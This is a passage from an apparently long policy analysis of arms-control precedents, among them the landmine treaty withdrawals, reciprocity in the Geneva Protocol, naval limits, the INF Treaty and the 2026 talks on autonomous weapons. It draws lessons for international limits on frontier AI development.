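Polish politicians had also changed their minds about how useful mines were. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the parliamentary defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million anti-personnel mines at the start of the invasion and that this had greatly delayed the Russians. She argued that there would be mines on Polish soil in any conflict, and that the only question was whether some of them would be Polish. Her figure is hard to accept without more evidence, because Ukraine was a member of the treaty at the time and use on that scale would have been an enormous violation. Human Rights Watch wrote in December 2025 that signs of new Ukrainian use had increased over the previous year, but that the scale was unclear.

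Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty banning anti-personnel mines for the rest of its war. Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not allow this and Ukraine remains fully bound. Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drones. Global Rift reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine had joined the treaty although Russia had not, but stopped complying with it while fighting Russia.

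The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged the others to leave early. If a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. A government that expects to need mines therefore has to leave before any fighting starts. The five governments did not give this as their reason, but the rule made waiting riskier. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem if they tried to stop members from withdrawing during a crisis.

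The treaty now has 162 members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the latest Landmine Monitor's reporting period. The states that left are preparing to rearm. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Zalewski says Poland will lay its mines only if there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression.

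Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals do not explain this total. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, had the most casualties. Three of the five withdrawals took effect only in the last week of the year, and the other two after it ended.

### When an armed outsider matters

Russia's refusal to join cannot by itself explain the withdrawals, because Russia had refused since 1997. By the time of the withdrawals, governments thought an attack was more likely and mines would be more useful in stopping one. CNAS considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it, and the Polish arguments fit that view. A state that keeps the weapon and stays outside the treaty matters much more to a member that expects to fight it and believes the weapon would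 help.

Even then, states respond differently. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in the mine ban. Lebanon joined during a conflict with Israel, which is not a member. Protection by an ally explains only part of the difference. American guarantees may have helped keep Japan and South Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but NATO membership did not keep Poland or Finland in the mine ban. Leaving the mine ban also had far milder consequences than leaving the nuclear treaty would, since a country that began building nuclear weapons could expect heavy sanctions and perhaps an attack.

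On this evidence, governments did not need every state to join before they adopted limits on weapons. They adopted the chemical and mine bans while important military powers were outside, and the one modern treaty here that could not take effect until a long list of states joined has never entered into force. Absent states had more effect on whether members kept to a limit, mainly when those members faced an armed state outside the agreement. However, these are only a few agreements, picked for their differences, so they cannot show how often a limit survives without universal membership. They also leave out negotiations that failed before producing a treaty, where a demand for universality may have done the most damage.

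For AI, these cases weigh against waiting for some 190 governments before adopting a limit. They give much less support to a limit that leaves out the United States or China. Most members of the mine ban gave up a weapon they could do without, but each of the two AI powers thinks it needs AI to compete with the other. If one of them adopted a limit alone, its position would be closer to Poland's than to that of most countries that signed in Ottawa. MIRI's draft treaty treats only those two as essential, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three states as essential and took effect within two years. The test-ban negotiators also made the nuclear powers essential, but they gave the same veto to dozens of other countries.

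## Whether past restraint depended on rivals doing the same

A government with one main rival cares less about how many states sign a limit than about what that rival does next. Some governments have therefore kept a right to respond in kind. Others have given up a weapon first and waited to see whether the rival would do the same. The Soviet Union signed a ban that followed one such step, but secretly violated it until the Soviet state dissolved.

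### Keeping the right to reply with gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but its parties could still make and store them. They agreed only "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this wording as a contract under which a party owed nothing to a state that had not joined, and could retaliate with gas if its enemy used gas first. Many governments stated these conditions explicitly in reservations when they joined.

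*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) names the two conditions. "Obligational" reciprocity limits a rule to contests between parties that have made parallel commitments, and "observational" reciprocity lets a party stop observing the rule once its opponent breaks it.

According to *Geneva Protocol*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, states mostly kept to the Protocol in the Second World War. The United States had not ratified it, but President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that Americans would not use gas unless their enemies used it first. So a government could make and keep a reciprocal promise without being bound by the treaty.

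Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol and still used gas in Ethiopia. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China but not on a large scale against American forces. Ethiopia and China had little ability to retaliate with gas, while the United States could easily have done so. This contrast is probably the best evidence that fear of retaliation restrained governments, though the attackers also had more to gain from gas in Ethiopia and China, because it works better against soldiers without masks.

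Threats of retaliation were believable because the great powers had kept their stockpiles, but a state that had complied with a limit on AI capabilities would have no forbidden system in reserve.

The later bans on biological and chemical weapons use the words "never under any circumstances", and most states with reservations to the Protocol have withdrawn them to match. An undated list in *Geneva Protocol*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, still includes 21 countries with reservations, among them the United States, China and India. Nearly all of the 21 have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars them from retaliating with chemical weapons.

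### What Morrow found about compliance in war

The political scientist James Morrow tested whether this pattern holds for the laws of war in general. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he argued that states comply when they have publicly accepted a rule and each can enforce it by retaliating in kind.

Morrow built the dataset with Hyeran Jo. In their paper *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006), each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy, in one war, on one of nine issues. Germany's treatment of British prisoners in the Second World War would be one case. The wars run from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, as Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book.

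*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of that book, gives fuller results. Morrow scored how serious and how frequent each state's violations were, then combined the scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases coded from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% noncompliance.

To measure reciprocity, Morrow compared the two enemies' levels of compliance. They matched exactly in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. This comparison can exaggerate reciprocity, because each side's conduct may be both a cause and an effect of the other's. He therefore replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a statistical prediction of it that did not depend on the other state's response. He still found reciprocity, but it was looser than tit for tat. Even when both states had ratified the relevant treaty, a three-level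 drop by the enemy, from full compliance to noncompliance, lowered a state's own compliance by only about one level.

What a rule covered affected compliance about as much as the enemy's conduct did. States complied best on chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing from the air, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners. They complied worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this order to how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, and the enemy can't easily tell whether the government ordered it, whereas a soldier can use gas only if commanders supply it.

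The good record of compliance on gas partly reflects how Morrow coded the data. He assumed that every state could have made chemical weapons and counted a state as complying if specialist histories reported no use, though many of those states may never have considered gas. He also found that when one state used chemical weapons, its enemy usually did not, as in Ethiopia.

Ratification by both sides made reciprocal responses 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases. It also seems to have deterred first violations. On the four issues where individual soldiers have little room to act on their own, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. Some of that gap may come from aerial bombing. No treaty in force covered it, so all the bombing cases fall in the group where neither side had ratified.

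Reciprocity was weakest, and the two sides' combined record poorest, when only one side had ratified, especially if that side was a democracy, although there were few such cases. Democracies that ratified tended to hold back even when the enemy did not. A state that refuses to ratify may have planned to break the rules anyway, so these results are weaker evidence against unilateral restraint than they seem. States rarely chose restraint when the enemy committed frequent, serious violations. Morrow found seven clear cases, all concerning wounded enemies.

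In the later book, Chilton gives the example of German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of Western prisoners and 57% of Soviet prisoners died. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi plans for the peoples of the east explain the difference in death rates at least as well as ratification does.

Morrow's evidence concerns wartime compliance with rules about using weapons. As with gas, only a few actors can order frontier training, in this case a government or a few companies, which makes compliance easier. But violations would be harder to detect, because a government may not notice a rival's training run for months, whereas soldiers know when they are attacked with gas.

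### Naval limits that could rise

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy refused to accept those limits. The treaty's "escalator clause" let the three countries respond to a rival's shipbuilding without abandoning the treaty. If one of them felt threatened by new ships from a country outside the limits, it could notify the other two and build more, and they could then increase in proportion.

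Japan left the naval talks in January 1936. Two months later Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937, and Japan did not accept it. The tonnage limit could rise if a country outside the agreement exceeded it. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was building within the limits. Japan refused, and that June they raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons.

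The clause let the three countries keep an agreement among themselves after their main naval rival had left it. Britain even said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being. But they had to guess what Japan was building, because it kept the design of the *Yamato* secret. Japan had already begun the ship, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Britain had also started its first new battleships before the gun limit rose, and those ships went to war with 14-inch guns.

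A rule on training compute could have a similar clause. If an outsider trained a model above the ceiling, members could raise the ceiling to the same level and keep the rest of the agreement. They would need good information about the outsider's model. A developer that had planned around the old ceiling would also lose time revising its plans.

### The missile treaties and China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

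In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty for five more years while it tried to bring Russia back into compliance, whereas a government following strict reciprocity would have built its own missile at once. It left in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type sixteen days later.

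China had never joined the INF Treaty and had built many of the missiles it banned. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, he said the United States would develop them unless both Russia and China agreed not to. He therefore had two reasons to leave, Russia's cheating and China's missiles, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The United States first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, which suggests that China was a major reason.

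New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2020 the Trump administration demanded that China join talks on its successor. China, which had a few hundred warheads in total, refused. A Chinese diplomat said China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. President Biden dropped the demand and, in February 2021, extended the treaty with Russia for five years.

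The demand had not brought China in, and the treaty survived only because a new president took office. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but they stopped exchanging data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and New START expired in February 2026.

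China's answer in 2020 resembles the one Salib expects it to give on AI, where it is again behind. A country that won't accept permanent inferiority may also refuse a common limit if the leader has already built up a large stock.

### Governments that went first

The table compares five first steps taken by the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. The offer in the second row depended on the rival also stopping.

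| First step | What the government gave up | Whether and when its rivals matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Nuclear tests | No, and it resumed testing after six months |
| United States and Britain, October 1958 | Nuclear tests, for a year at first | Within a week |
| United States, November 1969 | All biological weapons | By treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
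| United States, September 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons on land and at sea | After eight days |
| United States, April 2022 | Destructive missile tests against satellites | By many allies, but not by Russia, China or India |

The Soviet Union gave up little when it first halted nuclear testing, because it had just finished a long series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, which they did. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing from 31 October if the Soviet Union did so too. Soviet scientists carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped.

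The three countries kept to this halt for almost three years without a treaty. France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government cited French testing as one reason for resuming its own tests on 1 September 1961. It had prepared for them in secret during negotiations on a permanent ban, and it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months.

After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. This gave the Soviet Union a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. When the Senate considered a partial test ban in 1963, President Kennedy promised to keep the laboratories and test sites ready in case the Soviet Union broke it. A government that paused frontier training could prepare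 in the same way by keeping its research teams together and its chips in working order.

Nixon went furthest. In 1969 he renounced all biological weapons, confined research to defence and ordered plans for destroying the stocks, as Buergenthal records. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

Nixon made restraint on gas, unlike restraint on germs, conditional on what enemies did. The United States would not use gas first but would keep it for retaliation. A paper by Kissinger (1970), his national security adviser, set out a possible reservation to the Geneva Protocol that would free the United States to use gas, but not germs, if an enemy broke the rules. The United States kept that distinction when it ratified the Protocol in 1975.

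President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. By mid-1992 the United States had removed these weapons from its ships and most overseas bases, and Russia had brought back the Soviet short-range weapons held in other republics. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

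This was the fastest that a rival matched an unconditional step, but Gorbachev had survived a coup only weeks earlier and the Soviet Union was falling apart, so he had strong reasons of his own to gather up scattered nuclear weapons. The exchange shows that a first step can work very quickly with a rival that already wants to stop. It is much weaker evidence of how a confident rival such as China would respond.

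The 2022 pledge followed a Russian test that broke a satellite into more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Canada made the same promise within a month, and about three dozen states followed over the next two years. In December 2022, 155 countries supported the idea in a vote at the UN General Assembly. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only other countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles. None is known to have done so again in the two years after the pledge, but such tests were already rare, so the pledge may have made no difference to them.

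Osgood advised governments to keep taking small steps even if the rival did not respond for a long time. In the satellite case, the United States could do this at little risk because it kept its interceptors and could still test them without hitting anything.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union at first resisted a separate treaty on biological weapons because it wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that objection in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The United States finished destroying its stocks of biological weapons soon afterwards.

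The Soviet Union signed the treaty, helped to administer it, and secretly enlarged its existing weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built factories that could produce them in large quantities.

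The convention had no inspectors, so outsiders depended on accidents and informers to detect violations. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention and seventeen years after it entered into force.

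The complying states suffered less than this record might suggest. No government is known to have used the weapons against them, and the Soviet Union couldn't use the weapons to pressure them into concessions because it kept the weapons secret. The United States could also have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. But the secrecy deprived it of warning. In a war, Soviet forces might have spread diseases for which Western armies had neither vaccines nor treatments, and Western governments would have had little time to develop any.

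Many Soviet scientists apparently thought they were only matching a secret American programme. Ken Alibek, second in command of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues believed one existed. If so, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons failed partly because the Soviet Union did not believe it. He had opened some former weapons laboratories to visitors, but he could not prove that there were no others.

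A secret AI project could do its rivals more harm than Biopreparat did, because its owner could use the system to speed up further research or to break into foreign networks without revealing where the ability came from. The Soviet case is therefore a poor guide to the harm a country could suffer if a rival exploited its restraint in AI, though it is more useful for estimating how long a large organisation can keep a secret when nobody has the right to inspect it.

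### Whether states gave up only what they did not need

A simpler explanation for much of this history is that governments abandon weapons they don't value, whatever their rivals do. This fits Nixon's decision well, since his advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It also fits 1991, when the United States no longer needed artillery shells in Germany to repel a Soviet invasion.

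The explanation is weaker for weapons that governments limited by mutual agreement. Admirals in the 1930s still regarded the battleship as the centre of a fleet. The American missiles that the INF Treaty removed could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and NATO governments had accepted them despite huge protests. CNAS also calls it too simple to say that states can never ban a weapon with military value. It argues that armies in the heat of war hold back because they fear enemy reprisal, not international disapproval.

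A weapon's value and reciprocity between rivals can each explain different decisions. In these cases, governments unconditionally gave up weapons they could do without, but insisted on matching limits for weapons they valued. They later loosened or ended those limits as a rival or a country outside the agreement built more. Nixon's separate treatment of germ weapons and gas fits this pattern, since the army still thought gas was worth keeping as a deterrent.

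American and Chinese leaders clearly value AI, so judging by this record, they would probably accept any serious limit only if their rivals did too. They might make a small sacrifice without that condition, because a government can value AI highly and still care little about having its next model two months sooner.

### Powerful technologies without a substitute

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They do see a strong precedent for non-proliferation, in which a few powers keep a technology, agree on norms for its use and deny it to everyone else. They attribute the treaties that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals to diminishing returns, since one more warhead added little once each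 country could retaliate after any attack.

Most of the cases here support them. The United States had nuclear weapons in place of biological ones, and missiles on aircraft and ships in place of those it gave up under the INF Treaty. A country that stopped nuclear tests still had the bombs it had already designed. The first attempt to give up nuclear weapons themselves failed. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its bombs to an international authority once inspections and penalties were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first.

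Battleships are the hardest case for the claim. From 1922 the main naval powers limited the size, guns and number of their battleships, which they considered the decisive weapon at sea, and started almost no new ones for more than a decade. Aircraft carriers later replaced battleships, but few admirals expected that at the time, so a substitute was hardly ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the powers kept large fleets of existing battleships and restricted only further growth. The claim would then hold, but it would be less discouraging for AI, because a cap on new training runs would also let governments keep the models they already had.

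The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is another possible exception. It held for thirty years, until the United States left because it wanted protection against countries such as North Korea. However, the defences of the 1970s were probably not powerful, since they could not have stopped a large attack. Each side could rely on the threat of retaliation instead.

These arguments show that the answer depends heavily on what counts as "powerful" and as a "ready substitute". Once a state has managed without a weapon, observers can easily find something that took the weapon's place. Few military technologies are decisive, so the lack of a clear example could also be because governments have seldom faced the choice.

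For AI, the claim is strongest against a permanent ceiling, because a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive has no substitute for it. The claim is weaker against a delay, since a government that forgoes a model in March may still get the same model in June. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that major powers prefer agreements whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage. A wait of two or three months could meet that condition for the United States while it has a seven-month lead. China has no such lead, so it would have more reason to demand that the United States wait first.

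## Limits on military uses of AI

Governments have already negotiated under both conditions over what armies may do with AI, though not over how powerful it may become. At the United Nations, any one of 128 states can block a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States and China have made promises to each other about keeping humans in charge of some military decisions. Nearly all of this evidence is about adopting limits, and none of the limits adopted so far is specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a state has complied.

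### How one state can block a treaty

Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and a drone is not autonomous if its pilot decides when to fire.

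Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. A new protocol takes effect once 20 states have accepted it, and no state has to accept it. States that accept a protocol remain bound to one another even if a state that has not accepted it joins the war. But members adopt protocols by consensus, so a single state can block one.

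The CCW therefore requires near-universality at an earlier stage than the test-ban treaty does. Governments were able to finish the test-ban treaty over India's objection, but it cannot take effect until India ratifies it. Under the CCW, a state can stop the others from agreeing on a rule, even though the rule would never bind that state. A state might do this because a ban can put pressure on states that stay out, as the mine ban may have done.

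The need for consensus also weakens the texts that do pass, since each government can insist on removing whatever it dislikes most. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This slightly overstates the problem, because CCW members agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing up explosives after a war. Still, states that wanted to ban cluster munitions negotiated their 2008 treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban had done with theirs.

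### What the four powers wanted in 2026

The CCW's members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to agree on the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met in March and again from 31 August to 4 September. In the final week, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus on the final day.

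The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, says that using one requires control and human judgment, and lists ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, records a preparatory meeting held a week later. Brazil complained there that the experts had dropped language on reliability, predictability and traceability that had appeared in every earlier draft, and Austria blamed a few delegations for fundamental changes at the last minute.

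The United States argued that international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war, already covers these weapons. It preferred guidelines to a treaty and asked for several more years to work on how the existing rules apply. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that in early October the United States proposed a five-year process to draft a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted to finish within one year.

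Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how.

India supported further discussion but not yet negotiations. It asked the others to recognise that states "inhabit different security realities", and opposed any rule that would impede legitimate research and development or stigmatise new technology.

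China's position has been less clear. It says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers deliberately ambiguous. In September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. By November, according to Antena 3, it was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. China risked little by taking this position, since Russia and the United States were already resisting a treaty.

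None of the four said that it would accept binding rules if its rivals did. India came closest with its remark about security. The American and Russian argument that existing law is enough would apply even if every state were ready to sign. Their private reasons may be different, since both are developing these weapons and would presumably worry about giving up an advantage. But either could have asked in Geneva for a limit that also bound its rivals, and neither did.

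Singapore made the clearest case for universality. Its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons joined. This is the narrower form of universality, which requires only those states to join.

### The review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, taking part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. No other state backed Russia's demand, yet the members spent much of the week in informal closed talks.

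Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules to keep machines from killing without human control. Some 100 states supported binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*. Early on 21 November, the conference settled for asking the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, but any member can still block that in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

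It is hard to tell how many states would have refused a treaty if Russia had agreed to one. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian thought the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise.

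Even the positions of France and Germany are unclear. The Guardian counted them among the arms-producing countries that favoured a non-binding deal. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites NPR, which put them among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. Under a consensus rule, a government with doubts about a treaty can keep quiet as long as another government objects. The conference therefore shows that Russia was willing to use its veto, but it is poor evidence that Russia was the only obstacle.

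### Votes that no state can block

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state can veto its resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each one before the full Assembly does:

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
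| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Pending |

The Assembly has gradually asked for more. Its 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", and in October 2026 the committee called for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the 2026 resolution. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

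The United States voted for the first resolution in 2023. International humanitarian law, which it now calls sufficient, has hardly changed since then, so the change of administration probably explains its new vote better than any legal argument does. India opposed the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

These resolutions are not binding, but the same majority could use the Assembly to negotiate a treaty. In 2017, 122 states used this route to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do better, because some of the countries that could build them want binding rules. Singapore's objection would still apply if the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

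Several governments want to keep the issue within the CCW. Russia calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive, and keeping the issue in the CCW suits it because it has a veto there but not in the Assembly. India warns against creating a parallel set of rules. South Africa, which supports negotiating a treaty, also fears that using several forums would deepen divisions. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, though they would probably still need consensus to finish the negotiations.

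### Declarations for willing states

In February 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

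The declaration applies no matter how many states join, and a state's commitments do not lapse if a rival ignores them. The United States promoted it without first asking China to make the same commitments. This restraint is unilateral but mild, because the declaration is not legally binding and the American military already had a policy on most of the points it covers. Armies also have their own reasons to want weapons that work as intended.

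A series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration of principles, and the United States and China both declined.

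Delegates at A Coruña partly blamed the poor result on strained relations between the United States and its European allies. That may explain the American refusal, but not the Chinese one, since China had already declined in Seoul. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. As game theorists define the terms, that reluctance would fit an assurance game equally well. It is also a strange reason to reject non-binding principles, which a government could stop following whenever a rival gained from ignoring them.

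### Human control of nuclear weapons

On paper, the most successful of these limits concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join them. The American and Chinese governments both included this point in their accounts of the meeting.

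This sequence resembles the method that Osgood recommended, with a public first step, an invitation and a later response. But it is weak evidence that the method would persuade a country to give up something it wants. The United States got China to promise something it probably intended to do anyway, since it is hard to imagine Xi wanting to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not prohibit AI in the warning systems that inform that decision. A president could comply with the statement and still order a nuclear strike because an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. Neither government can check how the other uses AI in its nuclear command, and the statement does not give them a way to do so.

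### Two accounts of the Trump-Xi understanding

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 was broader, at least as Bessent described it to CNBC the next day. The Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff quotes alongside his:

| | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Who committed to what | Trump and Xi agreed on a rule | Xi told Trump what the two countries should do together |
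| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Role of humans | To be involved, with no autonomous "major military actions" | To keep AI "under human control" |

The two accounts are compatible, but a state could follow one and not the other. An army that let a drone choose its own targets might say that AI remained under human control because an officer had launched the drone and could recall it, but by Bessent's account the army might have broken the agreement. A laboratory that lost control of a civilian model would have failed to do what Xi asked without breaking Bessent's rule.

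Bessent also described the rule in two ways. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Hardly any autonomous weapon would comply with the first version, since such weapons select targets without a person. The second version would allow an army to let thousands of drones select their own targets after a general had approved the offensive.

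At the Geneva conference that week, the American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. This supports Bessent's claim that the subject came up, though it too comes from the American side. Neither government has published an agreed text or described how it would check the other's conduct, so if the American and Chinese armies behaved differently next year, outsiders could not tell which one had broken the understanding.

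### Why these promises are cheap and hard to check

A state usually gives up less by promising to restrict how it uses AI than by limiting the AI's capabilities, because it can reverse the promise quickly. An army that had kept a human in charge of its drones could change the software and its orders at the start of a war, while a cap on training would deny a government the more capable model for every purpose, including medicine and business.

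Some limits on military AI are harder for countries to accept than others. Leaders give up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because they want to make that decision themselves. A strict rule that drones must wait for human approval could lose battles, because the enemy can jam a drone's radio link and a drone that has to wait may then be useless. Ships defending themselves against many missiles have only seconds to respond, which leaves little time for human approval.

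Governments can keep a human involved in targeting decisions while asking very little of that person. According to Antena 3, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of its war there. If, for illustration, a single officer had approved them around the clock, that officer would have had less than a minute and a half per target. Twenty officers sharing the job would each have had about 29 minutes. Planners can allow more time by choosing targets in advance, but "a human was involved" could still describe either a careful review or a click on a list that software had prepared.

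A drone that selects its own targets can look the same as one under a pilot's control, fly the same route and hit the same kind of target. Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack. The attacker may have records that would settle the question, but sharing them would also reveal how its weapons find targets and where they fail. Coe and Vaynman found the same dilemma in other arms negotiations. Autonomous weapons probably belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", since the forbidden use is almost impossible to tell from the permitted one and armies are building autonomous functions into more and more of their systems.

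Requiring armies to log each decision to attack would help a little, because investigators could examine the logs after a suspected violation. Brazil wanted to keep references to traceability in the experts' report, which would have been a step toward such a requirement, but they were dropped to reach consensus.

Limits on military uses of AI are easier to accept than a high ceiling on training but harder to verify, because a change to a drone's software is much harder to notice than a large training run. Amodei set two alternative conditions for a deal with China: strong verification or, failing that, no decisive gain from cheating. The promise not to let AI launch nuclear missiles meets the second condition, because a state that secretly broke it would mainly increase the danger to itself. A ban on autonomous drones might meet neither.

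### Implications for limits on development

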